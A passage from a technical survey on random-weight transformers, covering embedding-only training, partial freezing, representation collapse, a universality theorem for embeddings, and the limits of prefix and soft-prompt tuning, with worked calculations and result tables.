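On the four algorithmic tasks, the random networks' activity is concentrated in a few directions but spread over many neurons, so training the embeddings did not pick out a small group of useful neurons and silence the rest.

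Fully trained networks are even more concentrated on three of those four tasks, so much of the concentration must come from the tasks themselves. Zhong and Andreas show that some of them need very few dimensions. To check brackets, for example, the first layer can compute the running total at each position and divide it by the position number. For "())(" this gives 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The second layer attends from the end of the string to the lowest value, choosing the later position in a tie. The string balances if that value is 0 and is at the last position. Here the lowest value is −1/3, at the third position, so the string does not balance. Each position needs only a few numbers, however long the string is.

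A rough count suggests why such tasks suit a random network. If the useful activity occupies $k$ directions in a network of width $d$, each frozen matrix acts on it as a $k \times k$ grid. This sets about $k^2$ conditions, because each number in the grid must have a suitable value. Training can adjust about $kd$ numbers by choosing the directions. With $k = 6$ and $d = 1{,}024$, there are 6,144 adjustable numbers and 36 conditions per matrix. The number of conditions grows as $k^2$ and also increases with each extra layer, while the number of adjustable numbers grows only in proportion to $k$.

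The explained-variance figures for memorization and stories are weaker evidence. Zhong and Andreas say the random networks do worse on these tasks because they use fewer dimensions than fully trained ones. For memorization, the difference after the last layer is only about one percentage point, though it is larger in the embeddings (27.5% against 15.0%). The random networks could also use fewer dimensions because they have learned less, since a network that has learned 4.5% of a table has less to represent than one that has learned 80%. The imitation experiment is more convincing because the researchers set the number of dimensions.

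### Freezing only some of the layers

Dong and colleagues froze parts of a transformer at their random values and trained the rest, which helps show which frozen parts limit performance. They trained much more than the inputs. In the memorization test, the version with random query and key matrices had 724,352 trained parameters out of 790,400, or 92%.

| What stays random | Retrieval | Chained retrieval | Memorization | Bits per trained number | Loss on Wikipedia text |
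|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 2.98 | 2.78 |
| Query and key matrices | 97.0% | 96.7% | 69% | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Attention pattern, which ignores the input | 11.2% | 48.6% | 67% | 2.18 | 3.73 |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 99.9% | 19% | 1.13 | not reported |

In chained retrieval, the network has to repeat the lookup several times. Given "adcada", it starts at the final "a" and finds the previous "a", which is followed by "d". It then finds an earlier "d", which is followed by "c", so the answer after two steps is "c".

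Chained retrieval follows the same pattern as simple retrieval. For memorization, the feed-forward layers matter most. When they stay random, the network stores only 1.13 bits per trained parameter, even though its attention layers and embeddings are trained. With random queries and keys, it stores 2.25. One sentence in Dong and colleagues' paper swaps these two figures, but the paper's accuracies and parameter counts confirm the order given here. The result agrees with the view that memorizing facts requires a trained layer to select the right fact.

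Random queries and keys also raise the loss on Wikipedia text only slightly, from 2.78 to 3.07, so they are probably not the main reason random transformers write poor stories. The random value matrices and feed-forward layers are more likely causes, though the missing figure in the last row would test this better.

### Vectors that grow alike

Dong and colleagues also trace subspace selection to representation collapse, the growing similarity of different tokens' vectors as they pass through random layers. On Wikipedia text, the covariance between different tokens' final vectors rose from 0.002 in random transformers with 2 layers to 0.054 in those with 32, although it dipped slightly between 8 and 16. In the network whose attention ignores the input, it never exceeded 0.003. They designed that attention to prevent collapse, but they also trained that network's feed-forward layers, so the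 comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found a similar collapse in completely untrained networks and traced how it starts. They fed unrelated random sequences into 12-layer networks and compared the final vectors by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for those that point the same way. The average similarity was 0.46 in complete networks, 0.25 in networks with only feed-forward layers, and about 0.0001 in networks with only attention layers.

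The feed-forward layers start the collapse because their nonlinear function treats positive and negative numbers differently. ReLU, the simplest such function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output vectors all point partly in the same direction. After one random ReLU layer, two unrelated vectors have an expected similarity of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

Attention then amplifies the common part. Suppose a head simply averages $T$ such vectors. The part they share, $1/\pi$ of the squared length, is unaffected, while the unrelated remainders partly cancel and shrink to $1/T$ of their squared length. The similarity between the averages of two different sequences becomes

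$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi + (1 - 1/\pi)/T} = \frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}$$

For 128 tokens, the similarity is 0.98. In this simplified setting, replacing the averaging with a second feed-forward layer would raise the similarity only to 0.49. Complete networks collapse more slowly because each layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

Collapse is a good explanation for why random transformers have trouble with depth. Accuracy on decimal addition falls steeply between 2 and 8 layers, and on TinyStories, Zhong and Andreas got lower losses with 2 random layers than with 4. Collapse explains subspace selection less convincingly. Explained variance measures differences between vectors, so a direction they all share does not count toward it. And if random layers caused the concentration, it should increase from layer to layer. In Zhong and Andreas's measurements, it does not increase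 steadily on any task. For decimal addition and brackets, the top ten directions' share of the variance rises after the first layer but falls after the second. For modular addition, the top ten directions account for 72.9% of the variance in the embeddings, before any random layer, and only 44.7% after the second layer. For stories, the share falls from 43.0% to about 32%. Training evidently produced much of the concentration in the embeddings, perhaps because only a few directions stay distinct through the network.

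### Few distinctions or many

Modular addition and the random table both take two numbers and return one. For modular addition, training can place the numbers on a few circles so that the same averaging step works for every pair, including pairs that weren't in the training data. For the random table, an arrangement that gives the right answer for one pair doesn't help with another, and the frozen layers would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of unrelated combinations. The two experiments used different widths, so comparing 100% with 4.5% exaggerates the difference, but the imitation experiment supports the same conclusion.

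Brackets and decimal addition also reuse a small computation at every position. Retrieval needs more directions because the network must distinguish many markers and values, but it handles all of them with the same two attention steps. In stories, common word sequences and a steady topic may need little from the frozen layers, but a plot requires the network to track who wants what and what has just happened. The number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of success, since 8,192 were enough for brackets but 10 million were too few for a coherent story about Max.

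## A proof that almost every random transformer can imitate any smaller one

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that an embedding can encode another entire transformer. Its main theorem covers networks made only of attention layers. If such a network is wide enough, then for almost any random weights, changing only its embedding can make it produce exactly the same outputs as any narrower one with the same number of layers and heads.

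### Universality and universal approximation

The idea comes from the universal Turing machine, a single machine that can carry out any other machine's procedure if its input includes a description of that machine. In Liu and colleagues' version, the description is the embedding. They call a transformer with fixed weights universal for a class of target transformers if, for every target $T$ in the class, there is an embedding matrix $E$ such that

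$$\mathrm{UT}(XE) = T(X) \quad \text{for every input } X$$

Here $X$ has one row per token, and $\mathrm{UT}$ is the fixed network, including its unembedding. The two outputs must be equal for inputs of every length.

A universal transformer can exactly imitate any transformer of a certain size by changing only its embedding, while its other weights stay fixed. Universal approximation is a different property, because the transformer's size and weights can depend on the target function. In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that for any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, some transformer approximates it to any desired accuracy. The prompting theorem in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* also concerns approximation, although its weights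 are random and fixed.

### Matching the attention, then the values

The targets in the main theorem have $L$ layers with $H$ heads each. They have no feed-forward layers, no layer normalization and no residual connections, which are the additions that carry a token's earlier vector forward. Each token enters as a vector of $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers, and each query or key has $d$ numbers. Head $h$ in layer $l$ computes a table of attention shares from its queries $Q$ and keys $K$,

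$$A^{l,h} = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top), \qquad Q = X^{l-1}W_Q^{l,h}, \qquad K = X^{l-1}W_K^{l,h}$$

and the layer's output is the sum over its heads:

$$X^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{l,h}\, X^{l-1} M^{l,h}, \qquad M^{l,h} = W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

The attention table multiplies from the left and mixes tokens. The matrix $M$, which combines the value and output weights, multiplies from the right and changes each token's vector. Because the two act on different sides, the layers can be multiplied out. For two layers,

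$$T(X) = \sum_{g,h} A^{2,h} A^{1,g}\; X\; M^{1,g} M^{2,h}$$

With two heads per layer, this sum has four terms, one for each sequence of heads that information can pass through.

The random network expands in the same way. Its frozen matrices are $R_Q$, $R_K$ and $R_V$, and its unembedding $U$ is also random and frozen. If $\tilde{A}$ stands for its attention tables, its output is

$$\sum_{g,h} \tilde{A}^{2,h} \tilde{A}^{1,g}\; X\; E R_V^{1,g} R_V^{2,h} U$$

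The two outputs are equal if the attention tables match and the products to the right of $X$ match for every sequence of heads. The proof establishes both conditions in three steps.

In the first layer, the random network's queries are $XER_Q^{1,g}$ and the target's are $XW_Q^{1,g}$. These are equal for every input if $E R_Q^{1,g} = W_Q^{1,g}$. If the corresponding equation also holds for the keys, the two networks have identical attention tables in the first layer.

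The second layer's queries depend on what the first layer passed on, so there is a condition for each pair of heads:

$$E R_V^{1,g} R_Q^{2,h} = M^{1,g} W_Q^{2,h}$$

The same condition must again hold for the keys. Since the first layer's tables already match, the second layer's match too. For deeper networks, the proof repeats this step layer by layer.

Finally, the values have to match along each complete sequence of heads:

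$$E R_V^{1,g} R_V^{2,h} U = M^{1,g} M^{2,h}$$

In every condition, $E$ multiplies a known random matrix and the result must equal a known matrix from the target. Placing all the random matrices side by side in one large matrix $R_{\text{all}}$, and the target's matrices in $W_{\text{all}}$, turns the problem into a single linear system:

$$E R_{\text{all}} = W_{\text{all}}$$

This system has a solution for every target if the columns of $R_{\text{all}}$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The columns can be independent only if their number does not exceed the network's width.

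Random columns are almost certain to be independent. When $R_{\text{all}}$ is square, its columns are independent exactly when its determinant is nonzero, and the determinant is a polynomial in the random weights. A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area in a plane. Weights drawn from a normal distribution, or any other distribution with a density, land on such a set with probability zero. To show that the determinant is nonzero somewhere, Liu and colleagues construct a suitable choice of weights from zeros and ones. The argument does not depend on the target, so a single random draw works for all targets.

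### The width formula

The width that the proof needs is the number of columns in $R_{\text{all}}$. A layer that comes after $t$ others receives information through $H^t$ sequences of heads. For each of these, it needs $d$ columns for the queries and $d$ for the keys of each of its $H$ heads. Each of the $H^L$ complete sequences then needs $d_{\text{in}}$ columns for the output. For more than one head, the total is

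$$m = \frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d + H^L d_{\text{in}}$$

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments uses two heads, two layers, $d = 28$ and a vocabulary of 30 tokens. Each token is a one-hot vector, so $d_{\text{in}} = 30$. The first layer needs 112 columns, the second 224 and the output 120, for a total width of 456.

The embedding is about as large as the target network. It has a row of 456 numbers for each of the 30 tokens, or 13,680 numbers in total. The target has four heads, each with four 30 × 28 matrices, for a total of 13,440 weights.

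That near-equality is partly a coincidence of the dimensions. The embedding has to store a separate product for each sequence of heads, so it grows faster with depth than the target does. The table shows this growth for the dimensions used in the experiments, all with two heads per layer.

| Layers | Numbers per query or key | Width needed | Numbers in the embedding | Weights in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
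| 2 | 28 | 456 | 13,680 | 13,440 |
| 3 | 28 | 1,024 | 30,720 | 20,160 |
| 4 | 30 | 2,280 | 68,400 | 28,800 |

### The embedding carries the program

At width 456, the linear system has as many equations as unknowns, so once the random weights are drawn, the target determines all 13,680 numbers in the embedding. Multiplying the embedding by $R_{\text{all}}$ recovers $W_{\text{all}}$, which contains the target's first-layer query and key matrices unchanged. The rest of $W_{\text{all}}$ consists of products of the target's matrices, so the embedding also encodes the results of these multiplications, computed in advance.

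The random network has 947,568 frozen numbers, about 70 times as many as the target. They contain no information about the target, which can be chosen after they are drawn.

Liu and colleagues' network of zeros and ones shows more clearly what the vectors store and what the frozen weights do. One version of the two-layer example divides the 456 positions of each vector into blocks. One block of 112 holds the first layer's query and key weights. Two more blocks of 112 hold the second layer's, one for each first-layer head. Four blocks of 30 hold the final products. The frozen query and key matrices copy out the block that a head needs, while the value matrices keep the blocks that belong to the current sequence of heads and set the others to zero. These frozen weights select stored values but contain no method for checking brackets.

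Another version reuses the same frozen random weights in every layer. It can still imitate a target whose layers all differ, because the embedding contains those differences.

This result bears on Zhong and Andreas's view that a random network already has any ability that trained embeddings bring out. Suppose one target network classifies every bracket string correctly. Swapping the two answers in its last layer produces another target that classifies every string incorrectly, and the same random weights can imitate both. If the existence of a suitable embedding shows a prior ability, these weights could already do both, along with everything else a network of the target's size can do. We learn nothing about a particular network from its having an ability in this sense, since almost every set of random weights has it.

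The frozen layers arguably still do work that no embedding table can do, such as comparing and averaging tokens. The number of heads and layers also limits which targets the theorem covers. So even before training, the random network has the capacity to run programs of a certain size, much as a computer has the capacity to play chess before chess software is installed. Liu and colleagues suggest that much of what transformers can express may come from their input vectors, not their trained weights.

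The theorem shows that a successful embedding does not, in general, imply an ability in the frozen weights. The proof needs only the columns of $R_{\text{all}}$ to be independent, so the same inference would fail for a pretrained attention-only network that was wide enough. Zhong and Andreas's trained embeddings may work differently from those in the proof. Their networks also had feed-forward layers, normalization and residual connections, and training may have found solutions that rely more on what the random layers happen to compute.

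### The same count for other trainable parts

Theorems about other ways of adapting random networks give similar counts of trained parameters. LoRA adds the product of two thin trained matrices to each frozen weight matrix. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) prove that LoRA can turn a random feed-forward network into any shallower one of the same width if it also adjusts the biases. When the frozen network is much deeper than the target, this takes about twice as many trained parameters as the target has weights.

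In *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) train only the numbers that scale and shift each neuron's input. Their random network needs on the order of $d^3 l$ parameters to rebuild a target of width $d$ with $l$ layers. Training adjusts on the order of $d^2 l$ of them, which is the same order as the target's size.

Zeng and Lee's theorem also shows how a prior ability could reduce the number of parameters that need training. The rank that LoRA needs, and therefore the number of trained parameters, depends on how far the frozen weights are from the target's. In their experiments with networks of width 16, a random network needed rank 8 to bring the error close to zero, while a network already trained on similar data needed a lower rank. The sign of prior learning in these experiments was that fewer trained parameters were enough,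 since the random network also succeeded with more.

The words "already there" apply more literally to a theorem in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024), which covers random feed-forward networks in which only the biases are trained. In the proof, the hidden layer is so wide that it contains, by chance, units very close to those of any given target network, and the biases switch off all the others. The required widths are enormous, and Williams and colleagues treat the proof as "a statement of existence". Training still has to determine which units to keep, because the frozen weights don't contain that information. In an experiment, one random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks, using a different set of biases for each, and on most of them it did about as well as a fully trained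 network of the same size.

### The cost of depth

With one head per layer, the width required by Liu and colleagues' proof grows in proportion to the number of layers. A 12-layer target with $d = 28$ and $d_{\text{in}} = 30$ requires a width of 702. With two heads per layer, there are 4,096 ways to choose one head from each layer, and the required width is 581,520.

Some of this growth is unavoidable if the random network has to reproduce the target's attention tables. Liu and colleagues prove that any such method needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, even if the target's vectors contain only one number each. The bound holds even when the task is easier than it would be in practice, with the correct attention tables supplied and both the embedding and the unembedding allowed to change with the target.

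The proof is a counting argument. Each of the $H^L$ sequences of heads gives one equation that the embedding and unembedding must satisfy. The equations depend on these two only through their product $UE$, which has $m^2$ entries. If $m^2$ is smaller than $H^L$, the left-hand sides of the equations cannot all be independent, so some weighted sum of them is always zero. The target sets the right-hand sides, which can be 1 for one sequence of heads and 0 for all the others. If that sequence has a nonzero weight in the sum, the equations contradict each other, and no embedding can imitate the target.

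The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a width of 768, as *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* describes. For that many heads and layers, the lower bound on width is $12^6$ = 2,985,984, almost 3,900 times GPT-2's width. The width the theorem shows to be sufficient is far greater, about 28 trillion even for targets whose vectors, queries and keys each contain a single number. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a randomly initialized GPT-2.

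The lower bound does not rule out such a copy either, because a random network might produce the right outputs with different attention tables. No one has proved a lower bound for imitation in general. The proof also uses inputs of $2H^L$ tokens to keep the sequences of heads distinct. For GPT-2's dimensions, that is nearly 18 trillion tokens, while GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024, so exact imitation on short inputs might require much less width.

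Real transformers also have parts that the main theorem leaves out. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend it to residual connections and a gated type of feed-forward layer, but the required width is much larger. Adding a feed-forward part with 120 hidden units to each layer of the two-layer example raises the required width from 456 to about 7 million, and adding residual connections as well raises it to almost 16 million.

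The extension does not cover layer normalization, which divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation. That standard deviation depends on the input, so the networks' outputs would no longer expand into products of fixed matrices. It would also generally differ between the target's 30 numbers and the random network's 456, so the two networks would rescale the same token by different amounts.

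### Finding the embedding by training

The proof calculates the embedding from a known target. In practice, there is usually no target to copy, so gradient descent has to find the embedding from examples. Liu and colleagues tested this on bracket matching and on retrieval with one to four steps, the chained lookup described earlier. They trained both the embedding and the unembedding, although the theorem needs only the embedding to change. In the two-layer example, training both doubles the number of trainable parameters to 27,360.

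The table compares random networks, the network of zeros and ones, and fully trained networks. The random networks' results are averages over five draws.

| Task | Random | Zeros and ones | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention only* | | | |
| Brackets | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval, 1 step | 29.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Retrieval, 2 steps | 30.5% | 33.2% | 51.8% |
| Retrieval, 3 steps | 32.6% | 39.2% | 99.5% |
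| Retrieval, 4 steps | 35.2% | 39.4% | 95.6% |
| *With residual connections and layer normalization* | | | |
| Brackets | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Retrieval, 1 step | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval, 2 steps | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval, 3 steps | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval, 4 steps | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |

With attention only, the random networks do well on brackets but poorly on retrieval. Liu and colleagues put chance accuracy at 20%, because there are four letters and a fifth answer for when the lookup finds nothing. That baseline is too low for one-step retrieval, because the test strings never contain the same letter twice in a row, so the letter after an earlier "a" cannot be another "a". Guessing any letter other than the current one would be right about a third of the time, slightly better than the random network's 29.4%.

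Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to difficulty in training, because the theorem shows that the networks can imitate any target in the class. The fully trained network's 8.4% on the simplest retrieval task also suggests that training can go wrong. But the theorem only guarantees that a random network can match targets whose vectors have 30 numbers, and the fully trained networks in the table are much wider. A more direct test would be to train a small target on retrieval, calculate the embedding that imitates it, and compare the random network's score using that embedding with its score using one found by gradient descent.

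Normalization makes the largest difference. Random networks with normalization scored between 66% and 99% on the retrieval tasks, while those without it never scored above 58%, even with residual connections or frozen feed-forward layers. On two-step retrieval, adding residual connections raised the random network's accuracy from 30.5% to 54.3%, and then adding normalization raised it to 85.7%. The proof therefore does not cover the networks that learn retrieval.

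A rough calculation suggests one reason normalization helps. At the start of training, the embedding's entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the random weights lie between $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 28 numbers per query, the dot product of a query and a key in the first layer then varies by only about 0.0007. Every head therefore averages the tokens almost equally, and small changes to the embedding hardly affect where it attends. If normalization brings the entries to a size of about 1, the dot products vary by about 1.8, which is enough for a head to favor some tokens strongly and for training to adjust which ones.

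The network of zeros and ones scored at least as high as the random networks on every task in the table, and it reached 100% on all of them with residual connections and normalization. Gradient descent can evidently solve these tasks without the variety of operations in random weights, and it found good embeddings more reliably when the frozen layers did little more than sort and copy.

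## Soft prompts and prefixes on untrained networks

Researchers usually adapt frozen language models with soft prompts or prefixes, which cannot give each token its own vector as an embedding table can. Tuning prompts on untrained networks is therefore a more direct way than training their embeddings to test what a gain from prompt tuning shows about a frozen model. Few researchers have tried this, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments, on small networks that predict coin tosses.

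### What a prefix can change in one attention layer

Let $o$ be an attention head's output for a token when there is no prefix. The keys and values of a prefix compete for attention with those of the real input, the content. If the prefix positions receive a total share $\alpha$, the output becomes

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,p$$

where $p$ is a weighted average of the prefix's values. The share depends on how well the token's query $q$ matches the prefix's keys $k'_m$ compared with the content's keys $k_j$:

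$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k'_m/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k'_m/\sqrt{d_k}) + \sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Suppose a token gives 0.6 of its attention to one content token and 0.4 to another. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these weights become 0.3 and 0.2. The first token still gets 1.5 times as much attention as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio in this layer, because it depends only on the query and the two content keys. Optimizing the embedding table instead could change the query and both keys.

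Although the trained prefix vectors are the same for every input, their effect can vary from token to token. A token whose query matches the prefix well gives it a large $\alpha$, and different queries can pick out different prefix values.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) concluded from the fixed ratio that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. They argue that these methods can elicit skills a pretrained model already has, but may be unable to teach tasks that need new patterns of attention. If so, success with a prefix would be fairly good evidence that the model already had the ability. The coin experiments test this on networks with and without pretraining.

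### Adapting a trained coin predictor

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 100 coin tosses. For each sequence they drew a new coin, with a probability of heads anywhere between 0 and 1. The best predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of another head after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses as $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

They used a transformer with one attention layer, four heads and a width of 128, and an LSTM with one layer of the same width. After training, they froze each network and tuned a prefix of six positions on 256,000 sequences of 50 tosses from a new source. They compared four kinds of prefix:

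- six actual tosses, chosen by trying all 64 possibilities
- six pairs of probabilities for heads and tails
- six pairs of arbitrary numbers, which pass through the frozen embedding
- a soft prompt of six 128-number vectors, which bypasses the embedding and has 768 trained numbers.

They tuned each prefix from ten random starting points and tested it on 2,048 sequences of 200 tosses, four times the length used in tuning. The score is the cumulative regret, the extra prediction error compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias $\tau$:

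$$R(N) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(x_{1:N} \mid s) + \log P(x_{1:N} \mid \tau)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the network's prediction, $s$ the prefix and $x_{1:N}$ the tosses.

The first new source was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Soft prompts brought both pretrained networks to the best possible score, and performance fell only slightly on sequences longer than those used in tuning. The other kinds of prefix did not reach that score. Six real tosses are too little evidence to settle the estimate. After one head in six, Laplace's rule gives 0.25, and the next few tosses can still change that a lot. The soft prompt evidently put the network in a state that would normally take many more tosses to reach.

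The second source was a mixture of two coins, one with 20% heads and the other with 80%. Each sequence used one of them, chosen at random. No prefix brought either pretrained network to the best possible score. Soft prompts helped, but lengthening them from 6 vectors to 25 made little difference. Training all the weights reached that score in both networks, and LoRA reached it in the transformer.

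Genewein and colleagues explain the failure with probability theory. A predictor trained on uniformly random coins behaves as if it started with every bias equally likely and updated on the tosses. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, its belief about the bias $\tau$ is proportional to

$$\tau^h (1-\tau)^t$$

This curve has a single peak, at $h/(h+t)$, or no peak when there are no tosses. More tosses can move or narrow the peak but never split it in two. For the two-coin mixture, the network would have to begin with one peak at 0.2 and another at 0.8. After six heads in ten tosses, the 80% coin has become sixteen times as likely as the other, so the best prediction for the mixture is 0.76, while Laplace's rule gives 0.58.

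Over 50 tosses, the best predictor for the mixture has a regret of about 1 bit, because it has to learn which of two coins is in use. Laplace's rule has a regret of about 2.1 bits. The prefix could therefore have reduced regret by about 1.1 bits, but it achieved only part of that reduction.

The proof covers only prefixes made of real tosses. Soft prompts could in principle have put the network in a state that no tosses produce, but Genewein and colleagues found by experiment that the soft prompts they trained were not enough. Training may have missed a better one. The limit also depends on the pretraining data. If the data had left out every coin whose probability of heads is between one-third and two-thirds, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would have kept two separate peaks.

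### Adapting a network with random weights

Genewein and colleagues then tuned prefixes on networks with random weights, targeting the two-coin mixture and the random coins they had used to pretrain the other networks.

| Network | Target | Soft prompt of 6 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer or LSTM | One coin | Optimal |
| Pretrained transformer or LSTM | Two-coin mixture | Better than no prompt, but not optimal |
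| Random transformer | Two-coin mixture | Close to optimal for 50 tosses |
| Random transformer | Random coins | Close to optimal for 50 tosses |
| Random LSTM | Either | Very little effect |

With a soft prompt, the random transformer became a good predictor of both sources, although its weights, embedding and unembedding stayed random. The other three kinds of prefix had little effect, and 25 soft vectors did not do significantly better than six. LoRA, which changes the weights, was also very effective.

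These gains cannot be evidence of anything learned in pretraining, because there was none. Genewein and colleagues take them to mean that "relatively complex in-context algorithms are easily available in the untrained net". How complex the algorithms are is debatable, since both tasks require only the number of heads and tails so far. An untrained attention head that averages over the sequence already computes the fraction of heads, $h/n$. Suppose a prefix adds two positions whose values amount to one head and one tail. With equal attention to every position, $\alpha$ is $2/(n+2)$, and the formula for the layer's output gives

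$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{h}{n} + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This is exactly Laplace's rule. The frozen head averages, and the prefix contributes two imaginary tosses.

A working predictor needs more than this average, because the random feed-forward layer and unembedding would turn it into an arbitrary probability. The soft prompt must also shift the hidden vectors to where those layers happen to give suitable answers. Prefixes made of real tosses can supply imaginary heads and tails but have little control over the readout, which may be why they failed. No one has checked whether the trained prompts work this way. If they do, training the prompt elicited averaging from the network but taught it to convert the average into the right probabilities.

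The random transformer's performance fell quickly after 50 tosses, while the pretrained networks' performance on a single coin did not. This may be because the prefix loses influence as the sequence grows, as the attention formula suggests. If attention is equal across all positions, six prefix positions receive about 11% of it after 50 tosses but only 3% after 200, so a correction tuned for short sequences is too weak for long ones. The prompt fitted the lengths used in tuning but did not give the random transformer a general method for predicting coins.

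The random LSTM is a useful comparison because the two architectures behaved very similarly after pretraining. In a transformer, every later position can attend directly to the prompt, but an LSTM has only its running memory, which random weights are likely to erase. If each toss left half of the memory intact, less than a thousandth of the prompt's effect would remain after ten tosses, and the effect of early tosses would fade just as quickly. Training was also slow for the random LSTM and may not have finished, though Genewein and colleagues doubt that more training would have changed the outcome.

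### Two examples that no prompt can fit

The coin tasks suit a frozen attention layer because averaging already separates the sequences in the right way. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed a case where averaging does not. For a given one-layer transformer, they found two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce.

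The two inputs end in the same token but differ in the token before it. Their last tokens have the same query, so the prompt adds the same average value $p$ to both. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the attention outputs without a prompt, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the outputs that would lead to the right answers. The prompt has to satisfy

$$r_1 = (1-\alpha_1)\,a_1 + \alpha_1\,p, \qquad r_2 = (1-\alpha_2)\,a_2 + \alpha_2\,p$$

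So $p$ must lie on both the line from $a_1$ through $r_1$ and the line from $a_2$ through $r_2$. In three or more dimensions, two lines usually don't intersect. Suppose the first output has to move from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), and the second from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1). The first move requires the third coordinate of $p$ to be 0, and the second requires it to be 1. A longer prompt doesn't help, because its values still average to a single $p$.

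The feed-forward layer complicates this, since several attention outputs may lead to the same answer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues therefore assume that the vectors have enough dimensions for the requirements to still conflict. They also assume that the query, key and value matrices have full rank. Square random matrices almost always do, so the result applies to untrained layers as well as pretrained ones.

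This result does not limit embedding-only training in the same way. The two inputs differ in one token, and an embedding table can give each version of that token a new vector. This moves $a_1$ and $a_2$ separately, which a soft prompt cannot do in a single layer.

### Deeper networks

In a network with several layers, a prefix can change the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 in layers after the first. The first layer adds prefix values to the content tokens, in amounts that depend on each token's query. The second layer computes its queries and keys from these altered vectors, so its ratio can be different. The one-layer argument still applies within each layer to the vectors that layer receives.

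In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in large pretrained models. They tuned 32-position prefixes for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, then examined attention in the last layer on one example from each of two datasets. They removed the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining attention weights to sum to 1. This would have restored the original pattern in a one-layer model, but in these models the resulting pattern was clearly different from the original.

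They also compared the activations of Qwen2.5 3B before and after tuning, using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. At layer 18, the similarity was 0.88 with 16 prefix positions, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. With LoRA, it was 0.998. They treat this measure as a close approximation of the change in attention, but prefix values would alter the activations even if the attention ratios stayed the same. The attention maps are more direct evidence, though they cover only two examples.

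So Petrov and colleagues' limit does not apply unchanged to deep models. But a shift in attention isn't necessarily useful. The prefix-tuned models scored lower than those tuned with LoRA, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes this to the share $\alpha$. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes attention away from it, while a relatively short one has little effect. If every position gets equal attention, a 32-position prefix gets half of the attention on a 32-token input and 1% on a 3,168-token input.

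Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved a similar result for prompts made of ordinary tokens. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token. The formula suggests this when $\alpha$ is close to 1, since the content then has almost no influence except through the last token's query vector.

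Training a prefix in every layer lets it affect the network's computation at more points. Li and Liang found that performance dropped significantly when they trained vectors only at the input. They used pretrained models, so their experiments do not show whether the same would hold for randomly initialized ones.

Some arrangements avoid the fixed ratio even in one layer. Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, let the prompt positions attend to the content and trained an output layer to read the result. With a single prompt vector that acts as the query $q$, the prompt's contribution is

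$$f(X) = w^\top X^\top \mathrm{softmax}(Xq)$$

where the rows of $X$ are the content tokens and $w$ is the trained output layer. Training $q$ can now raise or lower the weight of each content token directly. In an image of a bird, for example, it can favor patches that contain the bird over those that contain background. Oymak and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, the arrangement can express more than an ordinary self-attention layer. It does not describe a soft prompt on a GPT-style model, where the prompt comes first and cannot attend to later tokens, and where the output layer stays frozen.

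### Prompts as tables and programs

At the opposite extreme, $\alpha$ is nearly 1 and the answer comes almost entirely from the prompt. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai use this case to build the kernel estimator mentioned earlier, a weighted average of known examples.

Each prompt vector $p_i$ stores one known example, with input $x_i$ and answer $y_i$. The input to the network is a single token $x$, and the prompt vector must satisfy

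$$A\,p_i = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad b^\top p_i = -\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2} + \beta, \qquad c^\top p_i = y_i$$

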